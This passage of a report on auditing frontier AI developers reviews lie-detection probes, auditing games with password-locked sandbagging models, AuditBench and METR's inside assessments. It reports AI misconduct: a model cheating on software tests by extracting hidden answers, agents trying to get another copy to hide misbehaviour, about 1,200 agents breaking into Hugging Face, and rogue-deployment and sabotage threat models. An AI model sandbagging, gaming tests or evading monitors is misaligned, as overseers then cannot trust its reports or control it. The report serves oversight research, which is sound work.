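Access to one hidden layer provided most of the benefit of full access. On average, results were slightly better with 100 transcripts and that layer than with 3,000 transcripts without it. Making the probe 25 times larger improved results by at most 0.035.

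However, the average hides large differences between the models.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 70B | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The extra transcripts more than made up for the missing layer with Mistral, roughly made up for it with Gemma, and fell far short with Qwen. A regulator who used one model to work out how many extra queries make up for less access could therefore be badly wrong about another.

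The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models picked wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from such users, the scores were 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. For probes that used hidden layers, training on more transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which affects the hidden layers, rather than the lie itself. An auditor looking for deception that nobody asked for should therefore expect a score closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

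These probes represent a human audit team poorly. They learned from up to 3,000 replies with known answers, which auditors rarely have, but they could not choose questions based on earlier answers, read a memo or interview an engineer. Goyal and colleagues treat the probes' scores as a lower bound on what an auditor with the same resources could achieve. The result about computing capacity is even narrower because it concerns the size of the probe, whereas evaluators mostly need computing power to run long tests or fine-tune a model.

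The main lesson probably applies to human auditors too, because it follows from the questions rather than the probes. A human auditor can also estimate an average from enough outputs, and also cannot tell from a bare "yes" which query produced it.

### Games between those who hide and those who search

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested human auditors directly in an "auditing game", in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but with so few teams, differences in skill could easily skew the comparison. It also cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, and asking a developer for one is very different from asking for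 the other.

This game also included no harmless models that an auditor might wrongly accuse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added some. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to underperform on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or repeatedly using double negatives. A "blue team" of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models.

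The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' activations, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

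Black-box methods failed partly because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. Examining activations worked better and correctly identified one sandbagger across many tests. But double negatives also caused false alarms, and the auditors did not know which signals to trust.

Fine-tuning was the most effective method. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored every sandbagger's full performance, but training on examples from other tests did not work. The single-answer training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters a great deal if an evaluator wants to accuse a developer of hiding something, but little if the evaluator only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the higher score is useful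 either way.

Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate rates reliably. Their red team also trained the models specifically to fool auditors, as a malicious developer might. Models that learned to sandbag by accident might reveal it in their written reasoning, but they might also resist fine-tuning better than models that respond to a password.

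Small samples are less of a problem when software does the auditing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

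| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
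| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Each relied on a second model to write many varied prompts and return all the answers, and without the second model the same techniques added nothing. White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of these, but the rate stayed at about 34 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

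Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that produced good clues on their own did not help the investigator, Haiku. It used them too little, could not tell useful signals from noise, or failed to turn a clue into the right guess. A better investigator might therefore gain more from white-box access. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and a developer might welcome a finding that auditors don't need access to its model's internals. But they published the models and the code, so others can check the results.

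"Black-box" access here also includes writing the beginning of the model's reply and bypassing the chat format, neither of which an ordinary chat window allows. An auditor could ask a developer for both, and granting them would reveal much less about how the model works than sharing its weights would.

AuditBench's results are more consistent with the earlier games than they first appear. Many of its models showed their hidden behaviour in ordinary conversation, so an auditor who asked enough varied questions would find it. The sandbaggers underperformed only on certain tests, where their mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, so more questions would not necessarily have exposed them. AuditBench's white-box tools also did not include fine-tuning or access to training data, which seem to have mattered most in the games with human teams.

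### When a model recognises a test

A model that sandbags unless given a password is an extreme example of a wider problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Taylor and colleagues note that leading models can already do this to some extent. A model can do so without planning to deceive anyone, since test questions often look artificial and it may have learned to be more careful with such prompts.

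Whether more queries help depends on how the model recognises a test. Suppose it does something harmful in 1 of every 100 ordinary conversations. If it behaves the same way in tests, an auditor who sends 500 queries has a 99 per cent chance of seeing the harm. Suppose instead that the model recognises nine tests out of ten, at random, and does no harm in those. The harm then appears in 1 of every 1,000 test queries, and the chance of seeing it in 500 falls to 39 per cent. Sending 5,000 queries raises the chance back to 99 per cent.

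But the auditor's queries may share a feature that distinguishes them from real use, such as tidy wording or an invented company name. If the model recognises every one of them, the chance of seeing the harm is zero whether the auditor sends 500 queries or five million. More queries would then only make the auditor more confident in a wrong conclusion. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence, as in the task with manipulated answers, where no number of final answers was enough.

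Auditors could make their tests more realistic, perhaps by copying real conversations, though they would need the developer's records to do this well. They could also examine how the model behaved with actual customers. White-box access might reveal whether the model treats a prompt as a test, and fine-tuning can bring out a concealed ability. None of these methods is certain to work. People can easily misread activations, as the blue team's false alarms show, and fine-tuning reveals what a model can do, which may differ from what it will do when nobody is checking.

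### Four levels of assurance

Before most of this evidence existed, Brundage and colleagues had to decide how much confidence each kind of access deserves. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are based on the auditor's access, the length of the audit, and the auditor's freedom to investigate.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning and word probabilities, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | No glaring problem in one system, if the company's statements are true |
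| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined; the audit can catch negligence and selective reporting |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The audit can catch most concealment and corner-cutting |
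| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on computing hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The audit can catch deliberate deception, reliably enough to verify a treaty |

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. At the time, they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 impossible.

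The experiments give some support for moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor already gets word probabilities, which helped the lie detectors a little, but the large improvement came with the first hidden layer. The case for AAL-2 is therefore good if "grey-box" access includes some activations, but weak if it only gives auditors more time to examine the outputs. Full white-box access added little beyond that first layer for detecting lies, but it added more for detecting manipulated answers, where the layer nearest the input was useful.

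Auditors may need permission to fine-tune models earlier on the scale, at AAL-2, even if the developer saves full white-box access for AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to investigate sandbagging, and fine-tuning was the only method in the sandbagging game that reliably brought out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues described how a developer could allow fine-tuning through a controlled interface without letting anyone copy the weights.

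The other steps rest on judgement. No experiment has varied organisational access, so nobody has measured how much an auditor gains from decision records, staff interviews or the right to examine any part of the company. Nobody has varied the length of an audit while keeping access the same, either. When the blue team got 80 extra hours, it also got permission to train the models, and that permission probably explains the improvement better than the extra time does.

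Part of this judgement is fairly safe, since only records or witnesses can show whether managers ignored a bad test result. But the experiments do not show how many records an auditor needs, or whether interviews reveal things missing from the files. The studies of bank examiners suggest that deep organisational access is valuable, but those examiners could also give banks orders, which may explain some of the benefit.

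Researchers could test organisational access much as they have tested access to models. They could write the files of an imaginary AI developer, in which the company reports a safety test it never ran. They could then randomly assign teams to receive summaries, the complete files, or the complete files and interviews with actors playing the staff. Some teams should get the files of an honest company, because the sandbagging game suggests that auditors who expect to find a culprit often accuse the innocent.

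## What analysts and testers learn without inside access

Most people who monitor AI developers never work inside one. Some grade companies on what they publish, and others test a model for a few days before its release. Financial analysts and auditors have also begun to examine Anthropic, which went public in November 2026.

### Grading companies on what they publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a twice-yearly report card from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public material such as system cards, research papers and test results, and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves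 how to weight the indicators, and the final scores are averages of these grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
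| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Every company scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety. Four of the eight companies in the winter edition got a lower overall grade in the summer, and only Meta improved. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain some of the decline. The other 35 indicators stayed the same.

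The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. If it published them, readers could see how much the experts disagreed. Morgan used this kind of disagreement to measure how opaque banks are. A C from all seven experts is much better evidence than a C that averages As and Fs.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, measures only how much companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell to 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, while Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but its models are not among the most capable, so frontier developers may not find it as easy.

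Stanford announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the fall in the average score is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. If nine companies averaged 50 one year and the researchers then added four that averaged 20, the overall average would drop to about 41, even if none of the original nine disclosed any less. Comparing the same companies on the same indicators would give a better measure of the trend.

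### Why these grades say more about disclosure than conduct

A grader can read a safety policy and judge whether it has clear limits, but cannot see whether the staff follow it. Two developers might both promise to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge. If one runs the test properly and publishes a short statement, while the other runs a weak version and publishes 40 pages about it, a grader working from the documents may well give the second developer the higher grade.

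Fourteen of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concern information sharing or the content of safety frameworks. Only four are scores on public safety benchmarks, which test how released models behave. For most of the rest, the panel must rely on press reports and the companies' own descriptions of their work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore warns that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

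Sometimes a grader can't find the facts they need by reading, because even the company doesn't have them. The panel criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. When pressed about one such strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

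Graders are better at noticing when a company changes a promise, because they can compare the old document with the new one. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached agreed danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

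The retreat also suggests that grades do little to restrain developers. All four companies weakened their policies even though they knew the institute would review them again within months. They might have weakened them further without the index, but nobody has evidence of that.

Companies have responded to the index most clearly by starting to answer its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies had taken part for the first time in the winter edition. Their answers gave the public new information, for instance on whistleblowing rules. But taking part also earns credit under one of the index's indicators, and it doesn't necessarily change how a company handles its models.

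Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and published a more detailed safety framework. The framework probably had more to do with approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union than with the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks around then, and xAI's grade fell.

### Ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

Testers use the model themselves, so they can check some of what graders have to take from documents. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) could query it for 10 business days, half the minimum that the AEF-1 conditions describe as often necessary. METR's five tasks included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a test of how well the model reasons about conceptual arguments.

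METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Test tasks provide some evidence about the future effect, but an outsider with query access needs information from the company to determine whether research had already sped up. METR said it had not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, or to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties (whether it reliably pursues the aims its developers intend).

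Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model was far from able to substitute for the company's research staff, and that internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

"Consistent with" is a weak claim. Results on five tasks might fit a 50 per cent speed-up as well as a doubling, since nobody knows exactly how test scores translate into faster research. Reading the sentence as outside confirmation of Anthropic's internal figures would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. METR drafted the summary of its work, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

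Other testers get even less time. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

Testers can avoid the developer's terms by waiting until a model is public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR worked with the developers on 12 of them and produced the other three, on models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, without any company involvement. No developer could edit those three reports, but they came too late to influence the decisions to release the models.

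### An estimate between 11 and 270 hours

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 and met a problem that more time would not have solved. METR's best-known measure is the "50 per cent time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

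GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In other tasks, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
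|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimate varies so much because the test includes few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. A model that honestly completed two of those five, failed two and cheated on one would have a success rate of 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the researchers drop that task and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. METR actually fits a curve to all its tasks, but the few long ones still strongly influence the top end.

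Each rule can be defended. A model that breaks into the scoring system has not shown that it can do the task, which supports counting cheating as failure. But it may have been able to do the task honestly and found a quicker way, in which case METR's usual rule understates its ability. Skill at breaking rules is also a dangerous ability in itself for someone worried about what a model could do in a real computer network.

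METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but the outside test contributed little to it, and some of the remaining evidence came from the developer being evaluated.

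METR had more than ordinary black-box access in this case. OpenAI let it read the model's unedited reasoning, use a version without the usual safeguards and see answers to a questionnaire about the company's practices. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use of the model, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that such faults were obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. That inference is shaky, because catching clumsy cheating does not show that a company would catch a more serious fault, which a model might hide better. METR partly recognises this, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It concludes that a traditional test before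 release cannot settle the matter, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Harder tasks and less certain scores

A test suite can measure a model only if it includes tasks the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs easy tasks to set a lower limit on what a model can do and hard tasks to set an upper limit. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration might therefore have been a statistical accident.

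METR revised its methods in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

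Longer tasks restore the upper limit, but METR would have to pay for ten months of skilled work to time ten people on a task that takes a month. If it instead estimates how long people would take, any error in the estimate carries through to the model's score.

Open-ended tasks test whether progress in coding and mathematics carries over to work that requires judgement. It may not, because developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, some abilities continued to improve exponentially on checkable tasks.

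These results make it risky to infer from a long time horizon that a model can do research on its own. Testers can use automatic scoring, which is cheap and easy for others to repeat, but it misses much of what researchers do. Expert scoring covers more of that work, but it depends on the opinions of a few people, and another group might disagree.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) describes it as the first frontier AI company to list and puts its closing market value that day at about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI was still private, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it was considering a listing in 2027. Investors could already own part of some other developers through larger companies, such as Google DeepMind's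 owner, Alphabet.

A company listed in the United States has to publish regular accounts, pay an independent auditor to check the annual ones, and tell investors about important risks. Investors can sue over false statements. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A financial auditor can check revenue against contracts and bank records.

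Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. Investors cannot learn from such a general warning which models have misbehaved, how often, or who decided to release them. Financial auditors do not check these things either, unless they affect the accounts.

Securities law mainly requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. As with materiality in audits, an accident that cost the company little could therefore go unreported even if it had nearly caused a disaster. Safety problems show up in accounts mostly when they become liabilities. For example, OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged people who later killed themselves. An auditor would ask what such cases might cost the company, but only after the harm had occurred.

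Analysts also tend to focus on money. In WGCU's report, Andrew Rocco of the research firm Zacks commented on how fast Anthropic had grown, and Janice Quek of CFRA on fears of an AI bubble. The studies of analyst coverage found that analysts restrain accounting manipulation and wasteful spending. That gives little reason to expect them to notice a dangerous model. Many shareholders will not look closely either. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that funds that automatically copy a share index would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

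A listing may still help expose safety problems by making it profitable to find them. Short sellers, who exposed some of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, can now bet against Anthropic and publish what they discover. They would profit only if the problem were bad enough to lower the share price. But the listing also gives employees a reason to keep quiet, because it has made thousands of current and former staff wealthy on paper and a scandal would cost them money.

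The AI Safety Index provides rough evidence that a stock market listing doesn't greatly improve safety practices. Among companies that have been listed for years, Alphabet's Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+ and Alibaba's cloud business a D-. The two highest grades and the two lowest went to companies that were private when the institute collected its evidence. The index covers only nine companies, so a small benefit from listing could easily go unnoticed.

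### What each outsider has to take on trust

| Outsider | Can detect | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Graders of public documents | Missing policies, weakened promises, poor scores on public tests | That staff follow the policies and that the company publishes its bad results |
| Testers with a few days' access | Abilities and faults that appear in the tasks they run | That the model behaves the same elsewhere, and what the company says about its internal work |
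| Financial auditors and analysts | Errors in the accounts, unreported debts, falling sales | Almost everything about how models behave and how the company tests them |

Graders, outside testers and financial auditors together would still leave some important claims unchecked. In September, for example, Anthropic said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. A grader could note that Anthropic had published the statement, and perhaps criticise it for giving too little detail. METR could test how well Opus 5.5 performed on research tasks, and a financial auditor could confirm how much the company spent on research. None of them could tell from this whether the internal measures were any good or whether Anthropic had reported them fairly.

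To check the statement, someone would have to examine the measures and see how the company's researchers work. METR studied the question from inside Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports that in November METR published a heavily redacted study claiming that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there.

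## Assessments carried out inside AI developers

Since October 2025, AI developers have given a few outsiders more than query access, letting them read unpublished documents, use unreleased models and question staff. METR has done most of the published work of this kind, mostly at Anthropic. There are too few cases to calculate a success rate, so each is best read as a case study of what happened and what might explain it.

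| METR's assessment | Question | Access and effort | Finding | Redactions and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Could Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage? | Full report, internal critique, written answers, interviews | Risk low, but some arguments overconfident | Small cuts, which METR thought justified; Anthropic revised the report |
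| Second sabotage report, March 2026 | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other internal material | Risk very low but not negligible; several weak arguments | Anthropic produced a new version within three weeks |
| Anthropic on automated research, May 2026 | Could a model that automates research cause a catastrophe? | Unpublished material from this review and an earlier one | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Anthropic prepared changes |
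| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could AI agents inside a developer escape its control? | Four developers, one month, internal models and their written reasoning | Six findings on agents' means, motive and opportunity | Companies approved which unpublished evidence appeared |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Seven agreed questions about OpenAI's agents | Three researchers, six days | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack | OpenAI published its own report the same day |
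| Speed of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Is progress speeding up, and is AI the cause? | 11 weeks, internal data, about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic's August risk report, November 2026 | Did Anthropic describe the risk from faster research fairly? | Public and private versions, other internal data | Risk low, but acceleration understated | Anthropic promised its own analysis |

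In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, also ran a pilot inside OpenAI. They found faults, which OpenAI has reportedly fixed.

### Reviewing a company's own argument

In its first sabotage report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would, on their own, take harmful actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code to help its successors, poisoning the data used to train them, or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic also relied on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the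 next.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the full report and a critique by an Anthropic team that stress-tests arguments like the report's. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which they expected their verdict to depend. Anthropic answered it, but METR could not publish the answers. The reviewers then asked questions that nobody could answer by querying the finished model: how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitoring software, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

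METR agreed that the risk was low but rejected some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated the model's weakness to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought that being easy to trick was hardly any evidence about competence. Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then give it less to do. METR replied that such a model might still pretend to be weak while it waited for a better opportunity. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without ever writing about them in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this.

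An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so at least 11 of the original 23 were removed, many because Anthropic changed its report. This is fairly direct evidence that a developer responds to outside criticism. However, the changes METR counted were to the report's argument, and improving it did not make the model safer.

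Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which covered details such as how it trains models and filters their data. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance. The only ones that affected its conclusions concerned how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that Anthropic shared this information with the reviewers.

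In its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR reached a similar verdict with less confidence. It worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR wrote that its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

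### A conclusion without enough evidence

The May review concerned the risk that a model might automate research and development in some field so completely that a catastrophe followed. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and its weaker models, based partly on the staff survey that METR criticised as too small and too coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one person's blank answer as a "no".

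METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had overlooked what could happen before AI automates research completely. If AI did 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast as people, and people did the rest at their usual pace, a project would take 19 per cent of the original time. Research would be more than five times as fast, although the company would still need its researchers. A survey limited to whether AI could replace them would not detect this speedup.

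METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. In March it had similarly relied on the model's record in public use. In both cases the reviewers used inside access mainly to judge Anthropic's reasoning, and based some of their confidence on evidence that any outsider could have used. That evidence becomes available only after a release, too late to help a company decide whether to go ahead.

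### Four developers in one month

METR also tried to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, in an exercise METR lists under March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then let METR study the danger of a "rogue deployment" for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a rogue deployment, AI agents operate inside a developer without permission or beyond its control. METR examined what harm such agents could do, why they might try, and whether the developer's defences would stop them.

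METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and reviewed unpublished evidence about how each company controls its agents. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which unpublished evidence METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether METR considered the withheld evidence important, even though they cannot see it.

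An assessor who examines several companies in the same month can compare them, as bank examiners do. If one developer reviews every action its agents take and another reviews one in a thousand, the second will find it harder to describe its practice as normal. METR's reviews of Anthropic's documents did not allow this kind of comparison.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, three METR researchers spent six days investigating how and why the agents did it. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked,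 rather than to steal the answers.

Three people reading 70,000 items in six days would each have to read nearly 3,900 a day, so the team must have relied on software for much of the reading. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the published report describes the method but leaves out the prompts and code. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the analysis exactly or check whether a differently worded prompt would have led to another explanation of the agents' motives.

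Agreeing on the seven questions beforehand kept a short investigation manageable but also limited what it could find. Investigators who are allowed to ask only how the agents cooperated will not learn, except by luck, whether managers had ignored earlier warnings.

### How METR estimated the speed of progress at Anthropic

METR's longest assessment ran for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether something would soon slow it down. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than safety staff expect.

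Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and spending on AI agents, internal surveys and figures on who had contributed to which advance. METR also interviewed about 15 important staff members, though some sensitive topics were off limits and the company refused a few requests for data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes these details from METR's report. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, gathering data and commenting on the analysis. An outsider can hardly understand such records without this help, but it meant that METR relied largely on the company it was assessing to explain them.

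The main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even the lower end, a 50 per cent faster rise, would be a large change.

Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which allows for scatter in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong things. METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which are easier to test and to train for than research that depends on judgement.

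The result also depends on when the acceleration is assumed to have begun. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. A trend that starts later is based on fewer models, so one unusually good model can distort it. By October, METR had scores for three more unreleased models, which should have made its estimate steadier.

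### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its public case depends partly on ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause, since developers have long improved models by training them with more computing power. METR was confident that this growth had not sped up. But it also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so ruling out computing power cannot settle how much AI contributed.

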